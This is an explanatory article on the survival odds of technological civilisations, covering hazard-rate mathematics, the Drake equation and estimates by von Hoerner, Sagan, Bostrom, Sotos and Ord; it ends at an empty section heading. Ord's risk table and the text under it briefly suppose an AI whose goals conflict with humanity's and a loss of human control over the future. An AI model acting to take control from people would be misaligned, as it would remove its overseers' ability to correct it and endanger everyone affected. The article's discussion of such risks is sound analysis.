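# Do technological civilisations destroy themselves? Survival odds and the chance of settling the galaxy

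## What it means for a technological civilisation to survive

A technological civilisation is a society able to alter its planet and to make signals or structures visible from other stars. Humanity has been one for less than a century. Some writers think such societies usually destroy themselves soon after they arise, while others think they can last for millions of years and spread through the galaxy. The answer matters to astronomers because it affects whether there are other civilisations to find, and to researchers who study global catastrophes because it may be evidence of how much danger humanity is in.

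The main difficulty in estimating how long technological civilisations survive is that we know of only one, and it has not ended, so we cannot work out a typical lifespan from it. Many empires and regional states have fallen, but they are poor guides because none could change the make-up of the atmosphere or signal to another star, and people elsewhere carried on without them. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote in *The Drake Equation Turns 50* that our own history is the only source of information about how long civilisations stay detectable, and that we may not be typical. Nearly every figure for the lifetime of a technological civilisation is therefore an assumption.

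Whether a civilisation survives also depends on who counts as part of it. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) counts as human civilisation anything that traces back to the people alive today, including descendants who have become a different species and machines that people build. By that definition, human civilisation could continue after *Homo sapiens* disappeared.

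### Extinction, collapse and going quiet

Extinction is the death of every member of a species. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) notes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 800 million alive. Much of the literature uses the wider term "existential risk", which also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so estimates of existential risk should not be read as estimates of extinction risk.

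Collapse is a lasting loss of technology and population that leaves survivors, who may or may not rebuild. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates it for ten imagined futures of Earth over 1,000 years. One of them, a low-impact society short of resources, starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it runs out and collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy it revives with a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. Over the 1,000 years this society is active about 38% of the time and collapses six or seven times, but it never dies out. Two of the other futures never collapse. The model's inputs are judgements about what each kind of society would be like and are not based on data, so the 38% is not a forecast. The simulations do show that a collapse need not be final, and that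 how much survives a collapse can matter as much as how often collapses happen.

A civilisation loses detectability when nobody could notice it from afar, whether or not its members are alive. Earth's radio output shows how this could happen without anyone dying. According to Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, a few powerful analogue transmitters dominated that output between about 1930 and 1990, producing the narrow-frequency signals that most searches look for. Since then, television has moved towards cable and the internet, and huge numbers of weak digital devices have taken over much of the radio spectrum. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, added up the output of the world's mobile phone towers and found a peak leakage of about 4 gigawatts. An observer 10 light years away with a telescope as sensitive as the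 Green Bank dish in West Virginia would not detect it.

Earth has not actually fallen silent. Military radar is still the strongest leak, as Saide and colleagues note. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, worked out how far away present-day instruments could pick up present-day transmissions:

- the radar beams that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids: 12,000 light years;
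- signals to distant spacecraft: 65 light years;
- mobile phone networks: 4 light years, just short of the nearest star.

However, the radar beams are narrow and intermittent, so an observer would have to be in the right place at the right time. If people stopped using such radar, Earth would become very hard to detect by radio, even if its population and industry were intact.

*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) generalised this argument. If a civilisation's technology improves exponentially, and searchers can recognise it only between a lower and an upper level, the time it stays recognisable is the logarithm of the ratio of the upper level to the lower, divided by the growth rate. With a million-fold ratio, technology that doubles every 25 years stays recognisable for about 500 years, and technology that doubles every 5 years for about 100. The ratio and the doubling times are rough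 guesses, and a long-lived beacon or a large structure in space would stay visible for longer. Even so, rapid progress could make a surviving civilisation as hard to detect as a dead one.

A civilisation's traces can also outlast it. Blanco and colleagues list the refrigerant gas CFC-12, which lasts about 140 years in the atmosphere, and tetrafluoromethane, an industrial gas that lasts about 50,000. Detectability is therefore a poor indicator of survival, whether or not we find traces.

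### Hazard rates and survival odds

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that a civilisation ends, given that it has survived so far. If the hazard is 1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. For small hazards this repeated multiplication comes very close to an exponential curve, and the general formula is

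S(t) = exp(−total hazard up to time t)

where S(t) is the survival probability, the chance of lasting beyond time t. To find the total hazard, add up the yearly rates (or, if the rate varies smoothly, integrate it). When h is constant the total is simply h × t.

The median survival time is the time by which half of a group of similar civilisations would have ended. Setting S(t) to one half gives h × t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the median is about 0.69/h. A hazard of 1% a year gives a median of about 69 years, and a hazard of 0.01% a year gives about 6,900 years.

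| Constant hazard per year | Median survival time | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 22,000 | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |

These rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured the true rate, and our own survival hardly narrows it down. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate that people have been able to both send and receive interstellar radio signals for about 65 years. A civilisation with a hazard of 1% a year would have a 52% chance of surviving that long, and one with a hazard of 0.01% a year would have a chance of more than 99%. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate, but only by a factor of about two, even though the median survival times differ by a factor of a hundred.

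Converting a loose prediction into an annual hazard rate shows how much it leaves open. Edge's *The Longevity Factor*, a short essay, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that a disaster to Earth, though unlikely in any given year, becomes "a near certainty in the next thousand or ten thousand years". If near certainty means 95%, the hazard is 0.3% a year over a thousand years but 0.03% a year over ten thousand, and a "disaster" could mean a collapse or something milder. A hazard rate is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which outcome it refers to and which causes it covers. For example, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the natural extinction rate at probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, but that figure excludes everything people might do to themselves.

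The hazard also doesn't have to stay constant. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) uses a formula from the study of machine failure and ageing, S(t) = exp(−(t/T)^k), where S(t) is the share of civilisations that survive to age t, T sets the timescale and k sets the trend. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does for living bodies. If k is below 1, it falls, as it does for proven technologies. If T is 1,000 years, 37% of civilisations reach that age whatever the value of k. With a constant hazard (k = 1), 1 in 22,000 reaches 10,000 years; with a falling one (k = 0.5), about 4% do, roughly 900 times as many. Much of the disagreement about long-term survival is about whether the hazard falls, and how soon.

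### The Drake equation

Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect now:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The definitions below follow the SETI Institute's *SETI 101*.

| Term | Meaning | Basis today |
|---|---|---|
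| R | Suitable stars that form each year | Observation |
| fp | Fraction of those stars that have planets | Observation |
| ne | Planets per system with an environment suitable for life | Partly observation |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Assumption |
| fi | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges | Assumption |
| fc | Fraction of civilisations that produce detectable signs | Assumption |
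| L | Average number of years for which they produce them | Assumption |

Drake compared his equation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six terms give the number of new detectable civilisations per year, and L is the number of years they remain detectable. The Green Bank group guessed that about one appears each year, in which case N, the number of detectable civilisations, roughly equals L.

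L is therefore decisive for anyone planning a search. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, assumes the same generous rate of one new civilisation a year and an L of 1,000 years. About 1,000 civilisations would then exist now, and around one star in 100 million would host one. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so searches to date could easily have missed them all.

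L also seems to bear on our own future. If civilisations like ours typically die within a few centuries, and humanity is no exception, we should expect the same. But that inference requires L to mean a lifetime, and writers have used the term inconsistently. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) says Drake meant the years a civilisation spends trying to communicate, while most later users meant the years before it destroys itself. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) instead gives "lifetime" as the early meaning and "detectable time" as the later one. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) explicitly sets detectability aside because it studies how long societies with energy-intensive technology last. Drake accepted either use so long as people were precise about it. Here L means the average time a civilisation stays detectable. A small L could be a warning if it reflects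 mass death, but not if civilisations merely become harder to detect, for example by replacing broadcast television with cable.

The average lifetime can also mislead. Drake imagined that 99% of civilisations are visible for 70 years, while 1% choose to broadcast for a billion years. The average is then about 10 million years, although the typical civilisation still goes quiet after 70. Drake was uncomfortable letting a few outliers determine the answer and preferred a figure of 10,000 years, arguing that a geometric mean gives outliers less weight. But the geometric mean of this mixture is only about 82 years, so the 10,000 must rest on some other assumption. The rare long-lived broadcasters may matter most in a search, but the median is a better guide to our own prospects, and it can be very short even when the average, L, is large.

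### The Fermi question and the rival answers

The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, many far older than the Sun, so other civilisations have had ample time to arise and spread. Why do we see no sign of them?

The question is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford observes that in Fermi's form it is just a question, which must have an answer, although people often call it a paradox. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. Self-destruction is one of many candidates.

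There are four competing views on whether technological civilisations survive. The bleakest is that they usually destroy themselves with their technology. The hazard rate stays high, and few last long enough to settle another world. A more hopeful view is that the danger is temporary. A civilisation goes through a period when it can destroy itself and has not yet learned to prevent it. If it survives this period, the hazard rate falls far enough that it can last a very long time.

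Other writers think that civilisations last but stop growing because of limited resources or their own choices. Such civilisations may survive for a very long time on one planet or a few, and a distant observer would see little of them.

The remaining view is that we see no other civilisations because they rarely arise. Crawford, for example, suspects that life, complex life, intelligence or technological culture very seldom appears. If civilisations are that rare, the sky would look empty whether they lasted a century or a billion years, and the silence would tell us little about our own chances of survival.

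## The view that technology usually ends in self-destruction

### Von Hoerner, Sagan and Shklovskii

The German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who worked with Drake at Green Bank, quantified this view in a 1961 paper called *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations*. He assumed that every technological civilisation eventually ends and listed four ways this could happen. To each, he assigned the share of civilisations that end that way and their typical lifetime. The last column shows the product of the two.

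| Ending | Share | Typical lifetime | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life on the planet destroyed | 5% | 100 years | 5 years |
| Only higher life destroyed | 60% | 30 years | 18 years |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 years | 4,500 years |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years | 2,000 years |

The contributions add up to a mean lifetime of about 6,500 years. All the inputs are guesses, and hardly any of the civilisations in the table have a lifetime near the mean. Nearly two-thirds of them destroy themselves within about a century, but they add only 23 years to the mean.

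Von Hoerner also estimated that any civilisations a searcher found now would be about 12,000 years old on average, because long-lived ones are more likely to exist at any given moment. Only about 1 in 200 would be at our stage. Most of the disasters he considered would spare simpler life, so he expected new technological species to evolve on the same planet after hundreds of millions of years, for a total of about four per habitable planet.

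A decade later, von Hoerner (1973) returned to the danger of war in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*. He argued that the balance of power between nuclear states is stable under some conditions and unstable under others, and that weapon systems go out of date about every seven years. If each changeover carries a 10% chance of war, as he assumed, the chance of unbroken peace falls to one half after 6.6 changeovers, or 46 years, which is equivalent to a hazard of 1.5% a year. No such war has broken out in the 53 years since, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, because at his rate a peace that long had a 45% chance. His 10% is also a guess, and it is a chance of war, which some people and perhaps some civilisations would survive.

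He also warned about population growth, and that warning has had a clearer test. He fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026, so some drastic change had to come first. Birth rates then fell across most of the world, and growth slowed. A trend that looks built into technological society can stop, and any estimate that projects a fixed hazard far into the future depends on the assumption that the hazard will persist.

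In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1963) thought von Hoerner's estimates of civilisations' lifetimes were very pessimistic. He considered two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within 100 years of becoming able to communicate between stars or "learns to live with itself" and lasts for more than 100 million years. His values for the other terms of the Drake equation gave one new civilisation every ten years, so the number in the galaxy would be a tenth of the mean lifetime in years. There would be fewer than ten if all of them destroyed themselves early, and more than ten million if all of them survived. He guessed that at least a few per cent survive, set the mean lifetime at 10 million years and estimated that there are a million civilisations.

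Three years later Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. In a passage reproduced on the readers' website Babelio, Sagan calls the pair "cautious optimists" and estimates that between 50,000 and one million civilisations are well ahead of ours. With Sagan's earlier values, that range requires a mean lifetime of 500,000 to 10 million years.

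The two camps disagreed less about self-destruction than these totals suggest. If only a few per cent of civilisations survive, more than nine in ten fail, which is a higher share than von Hoerner assumed would destroy themselves. The main difference was that von Hoerner gave no civilisation an unlimited future, while Sagan allowed a small minority to last almost indefinitely, enough to populate the galaxy. The galaxy could therefore be full of civilisations even if most destroy themselves.

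### The general argument

Later writers replaced von Hoerner's list of endings with a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. The most destructive act that technology makes possible becomes more destructive over time.
2. The means to carry it out spread to more governments, groups and individuals.
3. Defences arrive later than the weapons, or never.
4. One failure is enough to end the civilisation.

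If all four are true, a civilisation can survive only by preventing every possible disaster, every year, while the number of people who could cause one keeps growing. Even a civilisation that isn't unusually violent or foolish could therefore destroy itself. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans, so if it is sound it should apply to other technological species.

The history of nuclear weapons supports the first premise better than the second. In 1954, the United States tested a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima nine years earlier. By the early 1970s, according to von Hoerner, the world's arsenals held the equivalent of 10 tons of TNT for every person alive. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after the first bombs, and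 that no terrorist group or other private organisation is believed ever to have had one. He partly credits treaties. The physical difficulty of producing several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium also kept the number down.

The third premise is about half right for nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large missile attack. The superpowers made their forces hard to destroy, mainly by putting missiles on submarines, so that neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. This worked as a substitute for defence, but it depends on leaders who want to survive and would not deter someone willing to die.

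The fourth premise holds for extinction and for permanent collapse. Survivors of a lesser disaster might rebuild, as in Blanco and colleagues' simulations. In that case, the premise needs a further argument that recovery is impossible or that each recovery leads back to the same danger.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than caution, and we cannot uninvent a technology once we have it.

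His main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear physics. When the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need material that is very hard to make. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would have discovered it. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably have been willing to destroy a city, whether from hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

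Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and there is no dependable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People also have the usual wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

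He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the danger arises | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Greenhouse warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
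| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, so that even cautious, cooperative people use it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter |

A type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is why biotechnology has replaced nuclear weapons as the main example in this part of the literature.

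#### The ways out

The hypothesis describes what happens by default, and Bostrom says it does not mean civilisation is doomed. He considers four ways to change the default: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, making policing extremely effective, and establishing effective global governance.

He regards a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he favours holding back especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He expects little from changing motives in type 1 cases. Halving the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a black ball would require, and the number could be anywhere from one to thousands. If it is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, halving the number of willing people covers only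 about a third of one step and leaves most of the range unaffected.

That leaves policing and governance. To show what effective policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. However, surveillance would not stop a state from launching a first strike or make states agree on emissions, so the type 2 dangers call for global governance as well. He accepts that the objections to both measures may be serious, but sets most of them aside.

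The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. The second point matters for survival odds because a world government with total surveillance might remove one danger but bring others, such as permanent tyranny or a single policy mistake that affects everybody.

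Bostrom's hypothesis is weaker than the claim that technological civilisations usually die. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. Humanity could survive several such disasters. He mentions a stronger version about extinction and other permanent catastrophes, but the paper is mostly about the weaker one. He does not say whether the weaker version is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident it is false. The paper gives no hazard rate, so a figure for how long civilisations last has to come from elsewhere.

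### Sotos's model of many dangerous hands

The physician John Sotos supplied a formula for it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). Suppose that E people have the skills to end their civilisation, and that each has the same small chance, P, of doing so in any given year. One person fails to do it in one year with probability 1 − P. If everyone acts independently, the chance that all E people fail for y years in a row is

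S(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

For small P, this is almost exactly exp(−E × P × y), the survival curve for a constant hazard of E × P a year. The median survival time is therefore about 0.7/(E × P), and the mean is about 1/(E × P).

Sotos used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, to estimate E at about 180,000 people with the relevant skills. He assumed P, which has to cover the chance that somebody wants to cause a catastrophe, attempts it, gets the biology right, escapes detection and does enough damage to end the civilisation. The table shows how much depends on P.

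| Yearly chance per person, P | Hazard per year | Median survival time | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.18% | 390 years | 17% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.018% | 3,900 years | 84% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0018% | 39,000 years | 98% |

Our survival so far barely narrows P down, since even the highest value gives a civilisation a 70% chance of surviving its first twenty years with the technology. Nobody can tell from surveys or past crimes whether the chance that a trained biologist will end civilisation this year is one in ten million or one in ten billion. Sotos's conclusion, a median lifetime of decades to centuries, corresponds to the upper rows. The figure for E is also uncertain, because it counts people with published work in the field, and the number who could make a civilisation-ending pathogen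 may be far smaller, or zero at present. The forecasts for engineered pandemics, covered later, are relevant to that number.

Sotos also calculated that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left. This holds for any constant hazard, because half of the remaining civilisations are lost in each median survival time, and 80 halvings leave about one in 10^24. Even if all of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars had produced a civilisation at the same time, 38 halvings would be enough to leave fewer than one on average. That would take about 1,500 years with a median of 39 years, and about 150,000 years with a median of 3,900.

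An earlier model, in Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), has far more potential attackers than Sotos's but a longer lifetime. Cooper argued that every species that reaches space soon uses its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and then dies out when one individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. His model has ten billion people and a mean lifetime of 8,000 years. If the hazard is constant, each person's yearly chance of ending the world is about one in 80 trillion. With Sotos's 180,000 specialists in place of the whole population, the same lifetime would need a P of about one in 1.4 billion.

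Several well-known estimates of how long technological civilisations last are a few thousand years, but they don't confirm one another. Von Hoerner's 6,500 years comes mainly from civilisations that degenerate or lose interest, and Cooper's 8,000 from bioterrorism. Universe Today's *How Long Do Civilisations Last?* reports that the 5,000 years Rahvar and Rouhani published in 2026 is an upper limit, not a prediction.

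### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats people as independent, but their chances of causing a catastrophe probably rise and fall together. A war, an apocalyptic movement or a leaked recipe could make many people dangerous at once. Suppose that P averages one in ten million, but is a hundred times that average in one year in a hundred and zero in the rest. A bad year then ends the civilisation 83% of the time, and the median survival time rises from 39 years to about 83. Clustering lengthens survival because several catastrophes in the same year can end a civilisation only once. The effect here is a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in P.

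Assuming that the number of skilled people stays constant is a more serious simplification. If P is one in a billion but that number doubles every 20 years, the median drops from 3,900 years to about 140, by which time some 24 million people have the skills. The pessimistic case therefore depends heavily on the premise that the means of destruction spread to more people. P could also rise if software or laboratory automation makes success easier, or fall if vaccines and screening improve.

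The model has no separate term for defence, but one is easy to add. A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 has the same effect as dividing P by 100, so with a constant number of skilled people it lengthens the median a hundredfold, from 39 years to 3,900. If their number doubles every 20 years, as in the example above, the same defence only raises the median from about 140 years to about 270, because less than seven doublings cancel a hundredfold improvement. To survive indefinitely, a civilisation would have to improve its defences faster than the danger grows, until the danger stops growing.

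### When hazards are unequal

People differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, and Sotos says that such variation can only shorten survival. This is correct for people within one civilisation. All of them have to refrain, so the chance of surviving a year is the product of each person's value of 1 − P, and for a fixed average that product is largest when all the values are equal. The effect is tiny, however. If a single person carried the entire 1.8% hazard in the top row of the table, the median would fall by only a few months. It matters more that P is a true average, because a few very dangerous people can raise it even if nearly everyone else is harmless.

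Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect. Suppose half of civilisations have a hazard of 1% a year and the other half 0.01%. The average is 0.505%, but if every civilisation had that average hazard, far fewer would survive for long.

| Time | Survivors if half have 1% and half 0.01% | Survivors if all have 0.505% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 68% | 60% |
| 1,000 years | 45% | 0.6% |
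| 10,000 years | 18% | practically nil |

Almost all of the dangerous half is gone by the thousandth year, but about nine in ten of the safer half remain, and they make up nearly all of the 45% that survive. Averaging the hazards first gives the wrong answer because it assigns some of the dangerous civilisations' risk to the safer ones.

The same sorting can make it look as if civilisations learn to be safer. The average hazard across the mixed group falls from 0.505% a year at the start to about 0.017% after 500 years, only because more than 99% of the survivors belong to the safer half. Balbi and Ćirković's curve, in which the hazard falls with age, could therefore describe a group of civilisations even if the hazard of each one never changed.

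Uncertainty about a single civilisation has the same effect as variation among many. If P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion, our chance of lasting 1,000 years under Sotos's formula is about 42%, but putting the average of the two values into the formula gives about 0.01%. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes a similar mistake with the Drake equation. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had a great many civilisations or none, the average number would be large, but there would still be a 50% chance of there being none.

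Differences in hazard between civilisations are a serious problem for the claim that self-destruction explains an empty galaxy. After Sotos's 80 median lifetimes of 39 years each, or about 3,100 years, one civilisation in 10^24 is left if all have the same hazard. But if one in a thousand has a hazard of only one in a million a year, about one in a thousand is left, however quickly the others die. The few per cent of survivors in Sagan's estimate made the same difference. Self-destruction can empty the galaxy only if technology is deadly for practically every civilisation that develops it, which a high average hazard does not guarantee.

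Some dangers might be that uniform. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so if they allowed an easy way to destroy a planet, every civilisation that continued its research could find it. Likewise, the scarcity of bomb material that protected us would protect others too. Biological dangers depend more on the species. The number of people with the necessary skills, how often individuals act alone, and how closely a society watches its members could all vary enormously between planets. In his 1996 debate with Sagan over the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed a long-lived civilisation as only one of eight conditions for success, and a failure at any of the others would also mean that we detect no signals.

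## The view that the danger is high now and can later fall

Writers who think the danger is temporary use the term "time of perils" for the period between when a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and when it learns to avoid doing so. On this view, the odds of long survival depend on how long that period lasts and how far the hazard rate falls afterwards.

### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from Carl Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science and quickly gain the power to save or take lives on a vast scale. Some of them "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive. Others are less lucky or less prudent, and perish.

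In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations. In 2011 he added that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will have survived its most dangerous period.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives numerical estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. He dates the period of high risk from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either learn restraint or succumb to the accumulating risk.

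| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
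| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for about half of the total risk, and unforeseen dangers account for as much as engineered pandemics. A risk of 1 in 6 per century equals a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year.

Only the estimates for natural hazards rest on a long record. The upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year that Ord helped to calculate for natural extinction comes to about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to his figure for supervolcanoes. The larger numbers are judgements. He rated nuclear war fairly low because he knew of no established way that a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone. In *#72*, a podcast interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he explained that his AI estimate combined two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity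 then loses control of its future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are neither objective nor precise, and should only show the right order of magnitude.

Other well-known estimates are about as high. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation collapses by 2100 at 50%, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by the same date. These estimates are also opinions, and they come from people who had chosen to study catastrophes.

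Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, went back over four of the hazards. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved far. He did say which way each had gone:

- Climate change was down. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
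- Nuclear war was up, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the decay of arms control and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.
- Pandemics were mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, much sooner than experts had expected, but risky research on viruses continued and AI was making biology easier to misuse.
- AI was mixed, with more government attention but a faster race between companies. The talk predates the large advances of 2025 and 2026.

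Ord distinguishes the two changes in climate risk. Lower emissions reduced the danger, while the better estimate of warming showed that the danger had always been smaller than thought. Only the first is evidence that a civilisation can lower its own hazard rate.

### Why giving up technology is no escape

A species that never develops technology is not safe either. At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, half of such species would be extinct after about 690,000 years, and fewer than 1% would last five million. Any survivors would die when their star grew bright enough to make their planet uninhabitable, which will happen on Earth in roughly a billion years. A technological species can try to deflect asteroids, store food against a volcanic winter or move elsewhere.

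Suppose acquiring these abilities carries a one-off 50% risk of self-destruction but then cuts the natural risk to one in a million per century. For the first 700,000 years, a species without technology is more likely to be alive. But its chance of surviving five million years is only 0.7%, against 48% for the technological species. Even if nine in ten technological species destroyed themselves at the start, about 9.5% would still be alive after five million years, so technology would still improve the odds of surviving that long.

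The example depends on technology reducing natural dangers a hundredfold. Deflecting asteroids would not be enough, because in Ord's table the risk from asteroids and comets is a hundredth of the risk from supervolcanoes, which nobody knows how to stop. Protective technology can also create new dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord has misgivings about research on deflection, since the same methods could send an asteroid towards Earth.

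The example also assumes that people stop being a danger to themselves once they have the technology. Ord's estimate of the total risk is well over a thousand times his estimate of the natural risk. If that ratio persisted, technology would greatly shorten humanity's life, so the argument works only if the human-made risk falls.

### How fast the danger must fall

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that a civilisation has some chance of never destroying itself only if its total hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. This is because its survival probability is exp(−total hazard). The calculation leaves out natural dangers.

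With risks given per century, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If no single risk is 100%, this product stays above zero when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite and shrinks to zero when the sum grows without limit. Every path in the table starts at Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 6.

| Risk per century | Alive after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | Indefinitely |
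|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically nil | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 … | 60% | 41% | 19% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Halves, but never goes below 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 70% | 26% | 0 |

Even if the risk per century falls towards zero, it may not fall fast enough for a civilisation to survive. In the second row, the risk is 1/6 divided by the number of the century (1/6, 1/12, 1/18 …). The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the risk is instead 1/6 divided by the square of that number (1/6, 1/24, 1/54 …), the sum is finite and about 75% of civilisations survive indefinitely.

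In practice, the size of the total hazard over the relevant period matters more than whether the total over all time is finite. A civilisation on the second path is certain to die out eventually, but for about the first 1.7 million years it has better odds than one on the third, because its risk falls much faster at the start. In the last row, a leftover risk of one in 10,000 per century hardly affects survival over the first 10,000 years, but it removes most of the survivors within a million. Ord's estimate of natural risk is about that large, so a civilisation that merely stopped endangering itself would follow roughly this path.

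Ord guessed in *The Precipice* that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe. With a 5 in 6 chance of surviving this century, this means that if humanity does survive it, the chance of surviving all later ones is about 60%. A risk that starts at 1 in 6 and falls by a quarter each century would give almost exactly these odds.

### Why a richer society might make itself safer

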